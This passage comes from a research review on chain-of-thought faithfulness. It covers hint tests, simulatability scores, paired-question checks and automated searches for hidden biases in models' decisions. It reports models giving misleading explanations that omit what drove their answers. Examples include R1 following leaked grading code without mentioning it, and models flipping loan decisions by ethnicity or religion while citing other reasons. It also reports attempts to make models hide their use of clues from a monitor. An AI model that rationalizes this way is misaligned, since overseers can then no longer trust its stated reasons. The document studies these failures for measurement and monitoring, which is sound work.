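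Zaman and Srivastava ran their main experiments on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The usual hint test classified roughly 80% or more of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful for every model, task and type of cue. They then applied two other tests to these chains. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of about 60%. In the second, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

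These results show that the reasoning text often affects the answer, but not that it gives the real reason for the answer. Suppose that the professor's suggestion leads a model to write a false premise, and the premise then leads it to the suggested answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots could change that answer, so the chain would pass the test as faithful, even though a reader couldn't tell from it that the professor's suggestion had played a part. This is a realistic possibility, since the steered models of Cox and colleagues sometimes invented premises to support the answer.

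Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the cue's effect passes through the reasoning. Let x be the original question, c the reasoning it produced, x_h the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning written after the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then the two average effects are:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

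They measured the indirect effect by giving the model the original question together with the reasoning it had written under the influence of the hint. With the professor cue, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three tasks, even though none of the reasoning mentioned using the cue. This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer and isn't just added after the answer is fixed. It has the same limit as the test with dots, though, because a rationalization that influences the model's answer would also produce an indirect effect.

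In their remaining experiment, Zaman and Srivastava took 128 samples per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the cue. With the professor cue, this probability approached 90% at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and they attribute it partly to tight limits on length. But they drew more samples without making any of them longer. If 13% of a model's chains mention the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent chains is 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%, but someone who reads a single chain will still miss the cue 87% of the time.

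They reply that the figure hardly rose for the metadata and black-square cues, whereas random admissions should raise it for every cue. But the results would also look flat if admissions were random and very rare. If a model admitted using a cue once in a thousand tries, 16 tries would have only a 1.6% chance of producing at least one admission. The flat results also count against the explanation from compression, since naming a metadata cue takes about as few words as naming a professor. Gema and colleagues' experiments raise the same difficulty, because their models disclosed the same text less often when it arrived through a tool.

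The objection holds for explanations in general, but it is weaker for the hint test, where the omitted influence changed the answer and takes only four words to mention ("the professor suggested C"). Whether the omission is unfaithful depends on the definition. Leaving out a decisive cue violates the definition of Barez and colleagues, but under a looser one, an incomplete explanation can be faithful if what it does say is accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats a chain of thought that omits part of a decision separately from one that gives a wrong cause.

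Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing hint words don't by themselves prove unfaithfulness, and their evidence supports that. The repeated sampling also shows that Gemma could state the professor cue but usually didn't, so at least in that case, the model left out information it was able to express.

### When the task needs the reasoning

A chain of thought can also reveal a cue without stating that the model used it. In METR's main experiment, the answer to a difficult mathematics problem could be hidden in a clue that took some work to solve. For example, a note in a code change gave the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, and METR used only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. A correct answer was therefore strong evidence that the model had used the clue.

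METR wrote 131 clues and tested whether the models could solve each one without writing any reasoning. In 21,272 runs where they couldn't, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of solving it. In those three, the model may have solved the original problem instead.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In METR's example, a chain of thought attributes the calculation 8 × 2 + 7 to a dream. The relaxed definition counts this as faithful because every step is shown, even though the account of where the numbers came from is false. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on the complex clues.

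METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it classify whether the tested model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. For the simplest clues, which models could solve without any reasoning and often didn't mention using, o3 still identified about 99% of the runs that used one.

If one run in a hundred used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct detections and 376 false alarms, so only about a fifth of the flagged runs would be real cases. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, and the runs without them used problems that it sometimes could. The detector might partly be recognizing how the model reasons about problems it can't solve, in which case it would work less well on problems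 the model could solve without a clue. METR acknowledges this mismatch, and also that its prompts told the models to use the clues. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues and failed to defeat the detector, though METR doesn't regard prompting alone as a full test.

METR's result means that the amount of surplus information depends on how someone reads the chain of thought. A reader who looks only for an admission may learn nothing about the clue, while one who treats the same text as evidence may learn nearly everything by noticing that the answer appears without a derivation. The rest of the output then contains much less surplus information for the second reader.

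### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

The share of explanations rated faithful depends on the scoring method, even when the chains of thought are the same. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had changed their answer to match a cue, and scored every case in three ways. A list of 38 word patterns classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the list missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

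The differences between types of cue were much larger:

| Cue | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model appears to have given the answer earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata lists the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The model has gained unauthorized access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

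Young attributes the disagreement mainly to different standards. The word patterns match any mention of the cue, while Sonnet checks for signs that the answer depended on it. This explanation fits the first row well. In 883 cases with a suggested answer, the panel method found an admission and Sonnet didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. A model can easily write that the user suggests C and then argue for C on other grounds.

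It fits the metadata cue less well. A chain that depends on the cue openly must also mention it, so the stricter standard should never give the higher rate. Yet Sonnet accepted 297 metadata cases that the panel method rejected, so at least one of them must have made ordinary mistakes. Without human labels, the study can't establish which. (Young's separate figures for the word patterns on each type of cue also average about 82%, not 74.4%, so that overall number is somewhat uncertain.)

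The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the panel and 74.8% under Sonnet, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' different version of the test. The Redwood replication also found R1 far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had, but its score came close to the original when it used the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

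One of R1's answers in that replication shows why judges disagree. The question was about a patient who refuses insulin, and leaked grading code pointed to option B, appointing a legal guardian. In its private reasoning, R1 argued at length for option C, respecting the refusal, but noted several times that the code accepted B. The reasoning ended on C, yet R1 then answered B and gave a new justification that never mentioned the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because it had discussed the code and the answer had followed the code. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because it had argued against using the code.

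Unreliable judges also affect the dispute over incompleteness. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against 100 hand-labeled cases, only 36% of the admissions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on chains of thought that contained no hint words, and the results barely changed.

### What a hint-test score can measure

If the judge is reliable, a low score shows that the model's answers carry information its chain of thought usually leaves out, namely that the cue influenced them. This information comes from comparing the answers with and without the cue, since a single answer of C gives little indication of whether the professor's suggestion mattered.

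The score doesn't measure the size of the surplus, partly because it leaves out the cases where the answer stayed the same. Suppose a cue changes half of the answers from each of two models. The first model mentions the cue 80% of the time whether or not its answer changed, so it scores 80%, but its mentions carry no information about whether the cue had an effect. The second mentions the cue in 40% of the cases where its answer changed and never otherwise. It scores only 40%, but each answer's mention or omission of the cue carries an average of about 0.24 bits about whether the cue changed that answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines the unchanged answers, which made up 67% to 76% of its cases, and found that many models often failed to mention the cue there too. These omissions are harder to interpret, because the cue may have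 had no effect.

The score also doesn't measure how common silent influence is. Gema and colleagues calculate this separately, by multiplying the rate at which answers follow the cue by the share of those cases in which the explanation doesn't disclose the cue's influence. A model that follows 2% of cues and discloses this in 20% of those cases is silently influenced 1.6% of the time. A model that follows 50% and discloses this in 60% of those cases has a faithfulness score three times as high, but is silently influenced 20% of the time.

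A low score is even weaker evidence that a model *cannot* report an influence, because the result can change so much with another sample, another judge or another place in the prompt. Planted cues are also unusually easy to report because they are short pieces of text that the model has just read, whereas the essay grader's preference for length came from training and isn't in its prompt. METR expects simple influences of this sort, such as an applicant's membership of a protected group affecting how a model reviews a résumé, to be among the hardest to detect in a chain of thought, because they can affect the model without it writing anything down.

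## Do a model's explanations help others predict what it will do?

A hint test checks only whether an explanation mentions one planted influence. Researchers can instead measure *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict, or simulate, a model's answers with the help of its explanations. If the essay grader explains a 3 by saying that "the middle paragraphs are confusing", a teacher should be able to guess that the grade will rise once the student rewrites them.

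### From plausible explanations to predictive ones

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, were already using simulatability before chatbots became common. Many early tests of written explanations asked an observer to predict the answer to the same question the explanation was about. But an explanation that ends "so the answer is yes" gives the answer away. Asking the observer to predict the answer to a changed question, or counterfactual input, mostly avoids this problem.

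Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this version of the test to free-form explanations by language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but when asked whether that was hard to find there, GPT-4 answered no. Its explanation was coherent but gave readers a false picture of how it would answer related questions.

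For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions, then discarded those that the explanation didn't settle. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when an explanation settles more varied questions. On yes/no questions that require combining several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's explanations written after the answer were about as precise as its reasoning written before it (83.9% against 81.1%). How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

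Precision doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed, though, because a reader who saw only the original question and answer might also have guessed right 80% of the time.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues therefore have a second language model, the predictor, guess how the first model will answer a changed question. The predictor sees the original question, the first model's answer to it, and the changed question. It guesses once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Its goal is to match the first model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar predictor in training and warns it that simply giving the correct answer will not work.

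*Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG, is the improvement between the two guesses as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the predictor has gained 9 of the 30 points it could have gained, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%. An NSG of 100% means that the predictor makes no mistakes with the explanation, and a negative NSG means that it does worse with the explanation than without.

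The study covered 18 models from five families, from Qwen3 0.6B, which can run on a phone, to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records. The models had to predict whether someone had heart disease, had diabetes, would have breast cancer again, earned more than $50,000, would leave their job, or would respond to a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers.

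Mayne and colleagues chose the changed inputs carefully because automatic edits can produce impossible cases. When they tried an earlier method on the cancer data, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They instead paired each record with another from the same table that differed in at most two features. They also chose groups of similar records with a mix of correct answers. For the dilemmas, they varied how many people of each type were at risk. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and averaged the results over five predictors.

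Explanations raised predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11% for Qwen3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28% against 34%).

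NSG varied widely by subject. It was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the self-driving dilemmas, where several models scored below zero. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% there, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations.

### When every predictor is wrong

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong about what the model would do after reading its explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

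In one self-driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 reversed its choice when the researchers swapped the genders. It had justified continuing straight by arguing that holding course is generally better than swerving into a crossing, and that a car shouldn't intentionally hit pedestrians when it could hit a barrier instead. Neither reason depends on gender, so a predictor would expect the same choice in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same switch, after arguing that a principle against actively harming people should take precedence.

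The two answers are strong evidence that the stated principle doesn't fully explain the decision. They are weaker evidence that gender was the real reason, because each model answered each version only once and might have answered differently on another try. In a similar dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. That may have been accurate, but one answer per question isn't enough to check.

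The 5% to 15% figure calls for the same caution, because it counts every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, even if they had also been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may not have misled anyone. They may have only failed to correct a wrong guess, or the model may answer inconsistently.

In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes in sensitive characteristics such as race, sex and age made little difference. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. It reversed its prediction when the record described a Black, divorced manager instead, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both changed at once, so the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

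### Explanations borrowed from another model

Some of the gain might not come from information about how the model reached its answer. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often small changes would alter the model's answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the model's answer had stayed the same, and reading the explanation cut this to 18%. Any sensible discussion of the case might have had a similar effect.

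To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They compared the three strongest models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
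| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were more useful than borrowed ones in every family, by a margin too large to be due to chance. But borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what a predictor gains from an explanation seems to be general information about the case, such as which features a sensible judge would consider.

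One example shows where the remaining difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary and junior position. When her record was changed to show more education and three to five years in the job, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they used that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they used the other model's.

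Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model knows things about itself that an outside observer can't learn from its behavior. They point out that the advantage also appears in the Gemma models, which don't write a hidden chain of thought to consult. The results show that explanations reflect something specific to the model. However, the other model was giving reasons for its own answer rather than trying to explain the first model, and may never have seen any of the first model's other decisions. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of those decisions would be a much stronger competitor, and *Would this change your answer?* found no advantage for the model itself when another model learned from the same examples of the first model's behavior.

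The difference also doesn't require a model to inspect its own computation. If training has made GPT-5.2 give a lot of weight to how long someone has been in a job, the same training may make it mention that when asked for reasons. Its explanation would then be informative about its decisions.

### Other ways of changing the question

The tabular questions are unusually favorable to explanations because each record has 8 to 13 named features and the prompt asks the model to list the most important ones. The results range from large gains to none, depending on how researchers build the changed inputs.

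In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) measured NSG on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. NSG was −19% for Gemma 4 12B and −8% for Qwen3.5 9B, although the second figure is compatible with zero. The models rarely attributed their answers to the hint, so predictors probably had little reason to think the answers depended on it. This sample contains only cases where a hint had worked, so it is as unfavorable to explanations as Mayne and colleagues' tables are favorable. On questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, Luo and colleagues found an NSG between 1% and 10%, close to the 3% and 9% that Mayne and colleagues found for two other models on the same kind of question.

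Luo and colleagues then deleted the parts of each question that the explanation hadn't cited as an influence, and asked the model again. On the hint questions, this raised NSG to 21% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma, though with wide margins of error. The method makes the answer fit the explanation better by removing the hidden influence, not by getting the model to disclose it.

*Would this change your answer?* starts from surprising behavior in real conversations and looks for a change to the prompt that makes it go away. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were named "a" and "b". In cases like this, explanations from models with no special training in explaining themselves did not help any of five predictors. A likely reason is that the possible causes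 are open-ended, whereas a table already lists the relevant features. The cases are also unusual because they were chosen for surprising behavior.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, based their changes to questions on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which concern how informative, truthful, relevant and clear a speaker should be. They replaced a word ("car" with "sports car"), changed a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds"), added a relevant fact, or contradicted an assumption in the question. They also used follow-up questions that language models wrote freely. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. No type of change consistently gave the largest gain, and the ranking differed between the two judges.

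Human readers benefited much less. In the same study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, and the explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, or an NSG of 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail, such as a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs. The AI judge agreed with the human guesses only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with AI predictors may be a poor guide to what people would learn.

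Hong and Roth later tested reading comprehension in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), where the changed input was another question about the same passage. A chain of thought raised the predictor's rate of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for an explanation written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen 3 models, whose final explanations were more useful than their chains of thought.

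The type of question may account for this. Reasoning about one question can contain facts that answer another question about the same passage. In one example, the chain of thought included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, so the predictor could infer that the model wouldn't give a founding date for it. Such reasoning also helps predict models other than the one that wrote it. Llama's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about other models by an average of 18.2 points.

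All of these tests use short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that longer texts are harder to predict, because a reader might learn from an explanation that a summary will include the key event, but not how the summary will be worded. The predictor would need to guess properties of the text rather than its exact wording, and the experimenter would have to decide which properties count.

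### What the remaining errors mean

An NSG of 35% leaves 65% of the possible improvement unachieved. Information that the explanation leaves out is only one of several things that contribute to this gap.

A model's own inconsistency is one limit on how much its explanations can help. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always guessed the most common one. For Qwen3 32B, this ideal predictor would have an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. No explanation that leads to a single guess could therefore achieve about 22% of the possible improvement, and another 42% was achievable but not achieved. For Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding figures were 9% and 56%.

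The explanation may lack the information needed to close the achievable part of the gap, as when Sonnet left out race and marital status. The predictor may also fail to use information that the explanation contains. The chains of thought in the Qwen comparison were more than five times as long as the final explanations, and Mayne and colleagues suggest that predictors had trouble finding the relevant parts. A stronger predictor can apparently infer much of what a weaker one learns from the explanations. Averaged over the models, Qwen3 32B predicted 65.0% of answers correctly without explanations and 76.9% with them, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested on a smaller sample, predicted 79.4% correctly without any.

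Sometimes the missing information is unrelated to the model's reasons for its answer. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would rate a pea and a dollar bill as equal in weight, a reader also needs the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. A completely faithful explanation of the first answer could omit that weight.

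NSG measures what the explanation adds to the output, so even a perfect measurement of the missing information wouldn't measure surplus information, which is what the output adds to the explanation. To measure the surplus, an experimenter would give the predictor the explanation first and then add outputs. If accuracy rose from 79% to 88% when the predictor also saw fifty of the model's other decisions, the surplus from those decisions would be 9 percentage points for that predictor.

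The order matters in practice for Qwen3 0.6B, which had the lowest NSG of the 18 models. It gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor who saw one answer could already guess most of the others. When Mayne and colleagues compared predictors who had both the original answer and the explanation with predictors who had neither, the improvement was larger for this model than for any other Qwen model.

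## How can unmentioned reasons be found from a model's decisions?

Hint tests start with a planted cue, and most of the simulatability tests used tables whose columns listed the possible influences. But a bank that screens loan applications with a model may have thousands of decisions and explanations and no idea which influence to look for. It can still check whether decisions that ought to agree do.

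### The same question asked both ways

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of these responses included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased toward answering no and then produced a justification.

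A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favor yes or no across all questions of that kind, and the favored answer had to be wrong for the version it answered less accurately. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

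Alternatively, changing the wording may change which facts a model recalls. This could explain cases where a model gave the same film two different release dates. It doesn't explain cases where the model used the same facts in both versions but switched arguments. Those cases made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs.

### A search without a suspect

Reversing a question works because logic determines how the two answers should relate. For decisions about people, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences. They define an *unverbalized bias* as a concept that meets two conditions:

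- Changing the concept in the input shifts the model's yes-or-no decisions in one direction more than the other, by more than chance would explain.
- Among the inputs where the decision flips, the model's reasoning cites the concept as a justification in at most 30% of cases.

"Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. The search has six steps:

1. The researchers sort the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each.
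2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs, but not the decisions, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased evaluator. For each concept, it writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening it.
3. A second model follows the instructions to make two versions of each input. A third checks a sample of the pairs for unrelated changes, and the researchers discard concepts with too many bad pairs.
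4. The model under study decides on the original inputs. If its reasoning often cites a concept (in more than 30% of responses), the researchers drop that concept.
5. The model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs, then of larger and larger samples. Along the way, the researchers drop concepts that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of flipped cases, and those with little chance of reaching significance.
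6. The remaining concepts must pass a significance test that allows for the number of concepts tested.

The last step is necessary because 100 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if no concept had any effect. The researchers therefore divide 5% by the number of concepts, so the threshold for 100 concepts is 0.05%. They use an even stricter threshold in the early stages because checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely.

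### Counting the flips

Suppose a model decides on two versions of each of 1,000 loan applications. One version says that the applicant belongs to a minority religion, and the other names the majority religion.

| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 540 | 70 |
| Minority version rejected | 33 | 357 |

McNemar's test leaves out the 897 applications that got the same decision both times. If religion made no difference, the other 103 should split about evenly between the two directions of change. The test statistic is (70 − 33)² / (70 + 33), or 13.3, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3 times in 10,000. This probability is below the threshold for 100 concepts.

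The approval rates are 61.0% and 57.3%, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. An analyst who treated the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants would get a p-value of about 0.09 and probably dismiss the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated their 95% confidence intervals with a method for separate groups, which seems to explain why a third of the intervals include zero even though every bias they report passed McNemar's test.

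A single flip is much weaker evidence. In the example, 33 flips went against the trend. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, about 33 of the 70 flips in favor of the minority version were also due to chance, and nobody could tell which ones.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They found 52 unverbalized biases. The median effect was 3.1 percentage points, and effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Many of the biases overlap, because they counted swapping pronouns and swapping first names as separate concepts.

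| Task | Inputs | Models favoring women | Models favoring minority applicants | Other biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish fluency (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Good English (3 models), formal writing (2 models) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

Earlier researchers had found the gender and race effects in hiring by hand, using the same résumés. The effects of Spanish, English and formality were new. All the gender effects favored women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favored minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task covered only software engineering.

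In the loan task, one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, in favor of minority religions. In its reasoning about one pair of applications, Claude treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

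Ethnicity had a larger effect on Claude, 6.0 points over 1,490 applications. One applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. Claude rejected his application for suspected fraud when it described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when it described him as African American. The published effect and p-value imply that the decision differed between the two versions of roughly 150 applications, with about 120 favoring the minority version and 30 going against it. About three quarters of the 120 would then be due to the change in ethnicity, so the janitor's case is probably an example of the bias.

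Most of the proposed concepts turned out not to be hidden. For the six models other than Grok, the search covered 1,926 combinations of a model and a concept:

| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on the original inputs already cited the concept | 875 |
| Reasoning cited the concept when decisions flipped | 679 |
| No significant effect | 323 |
| Unverbalized bias | 49 |

Arcuschin and colleagues describe the 679 concepts as significant, which would mean that the reasoning cited 93% of the concepts with a significant effect. But their procedure drops cited concepts before testing their effects, so some of the 679 may have had none. They also report that QwQ-32B cited 96 of 99 significant concepts in the loan task, but their breakdown of those 99 lists 71 as cited, 25 as having no significant effect, and 3 as unverbalized biases.

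Whether the reasoning cites a factor also depends on the task and the model. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. In the loan task, Gemma 3 12B cited it in about 1% of cases where the decision flipped. In admissions, Grok mentioned race in its reasoning on the original applications 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These factors can therefore be put into words easily, but this doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 could have reported its own use of race.

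### Taking an input away

Researchers can also ask a model which inputs it relied on, then remove those inputs to check. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten vision-language models this way, which accept images as well as text. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. After the models had seen both, their self-reports implied that the summary alone, but not the poster alone, would have produced the same answer for 48.8% of films. When the models received each input separately, this was true for 25.5%.

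In another test, the models saw only one input and were asked what they would answer with both. They predicted a different answer for a median of 9.6% of films, but restoring the missing input changed the answer for 70.1%. Across four tasks, answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 settings, and no answers changed in the other two.

Part of this gap may come from how Javadov and colleagues worded the question. They told the models that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed that remark for two models, the median predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The models also had to name a specific new answer without seeing the missing input. A model might correctly predict that its answer would change but still have no better guess than its current one, because the answer could change in many directions.

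The models also answered a simpler question that avoids that problem, which was whether their input was enough to settle the answer. Among films where the answer later changed, they had called the input insufficient in a median of only 13.9% of cases. When they called it insufficient, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the 70.1% expected from choosing films at random.

Removing an input is also an imperfect test of reliance. In a driving task with 55 questions, the researchers knew which camera views contained the evidence. When the models' statements pointed to one set of views, that set was correct 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the removal test.

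### Where the search can fail

The search for unverbalized biases can't find a concept that o3 never proposes. Its results also vary: in five runs on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice. Arcuschin and colleagues tested its sensitivity by instructing a model to apply a secret bias, which the search detected in 34 of 40 cases. However, they took the concepts for this test from the search's own list, so the test provides little information about biases that o3 would overlook.

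An edit may also change more than the intended concept. In the published example of formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants time away with family, so the model might have responded to the mention of family rather than the formality. *RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score responses during training, found a similar problem. When a language model rewrote a text and then reversed the change, the scores did not return to their original distribution.

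The quality check catches some of these edits, but it also removes concepts that are hard to isolate. All three versions of résumé length failed because shortening a résumé also removed achievements. So the search would probably never test the essay grader's preference for length, even if o3 proposed it.

*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models may react to any change in a prompt, so the effect of a targeted edit needs to be compared with that of a harmless one. This is a serious problem for measures that count every changed answer. McNemar's test is less affected, because random sensitivity to wording should cause flips in both directions. However, the test does not correct for an editing model that consistently makes one version more persuasive.

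Moving the 30% threshold to 20% or 40% would reclassify few concepts, because the reasoning usually cites a concept either very often or very rarely. Only 8.2% of concepts had citation rates between 20% and 40% in flipped cases. But chance flips can lower a concept's measured citation rate. If half of the flips in the religion case were due to chance, and the reasoning never cited religion in those, the rate in the other half would be about 25% instead of 12.4%.

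The definition also counts a denial as a citation. A model that wrote "religion was not a factor" while favoring one religion would count as having verbalized the concept, although its explanation would be false. Grok sometimes wrote in its reasoning that demographic details were irrelevant to a loan, so the search may have missed biases that the model denied.

Finally, another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the reasoning cited a concept. It agreed with human labels on 84 of 100 samples, and its errors were more often marking an uncited concept as cited than the reverse. As a result, the search misses real biases more often than it reports false ones. Concepts wrongly marked as cited account for all six misses in the test with secret biases. Young found with planted hints that such judgments can also vary widely between judges.

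### Patterns that no single decision contains

Like the essay grader, Claude was given only one case at a time when it decided on the janitor's loan. A model may therefore be unable to detect, while making any one decision, a pattern that appears only across many. To report the pattern, it would need some other knowledge of its own tendencies.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had rated higher in a separate conversation. A single choice of hiking over chess would not reveal this bias, because a random choice could have given the same result.

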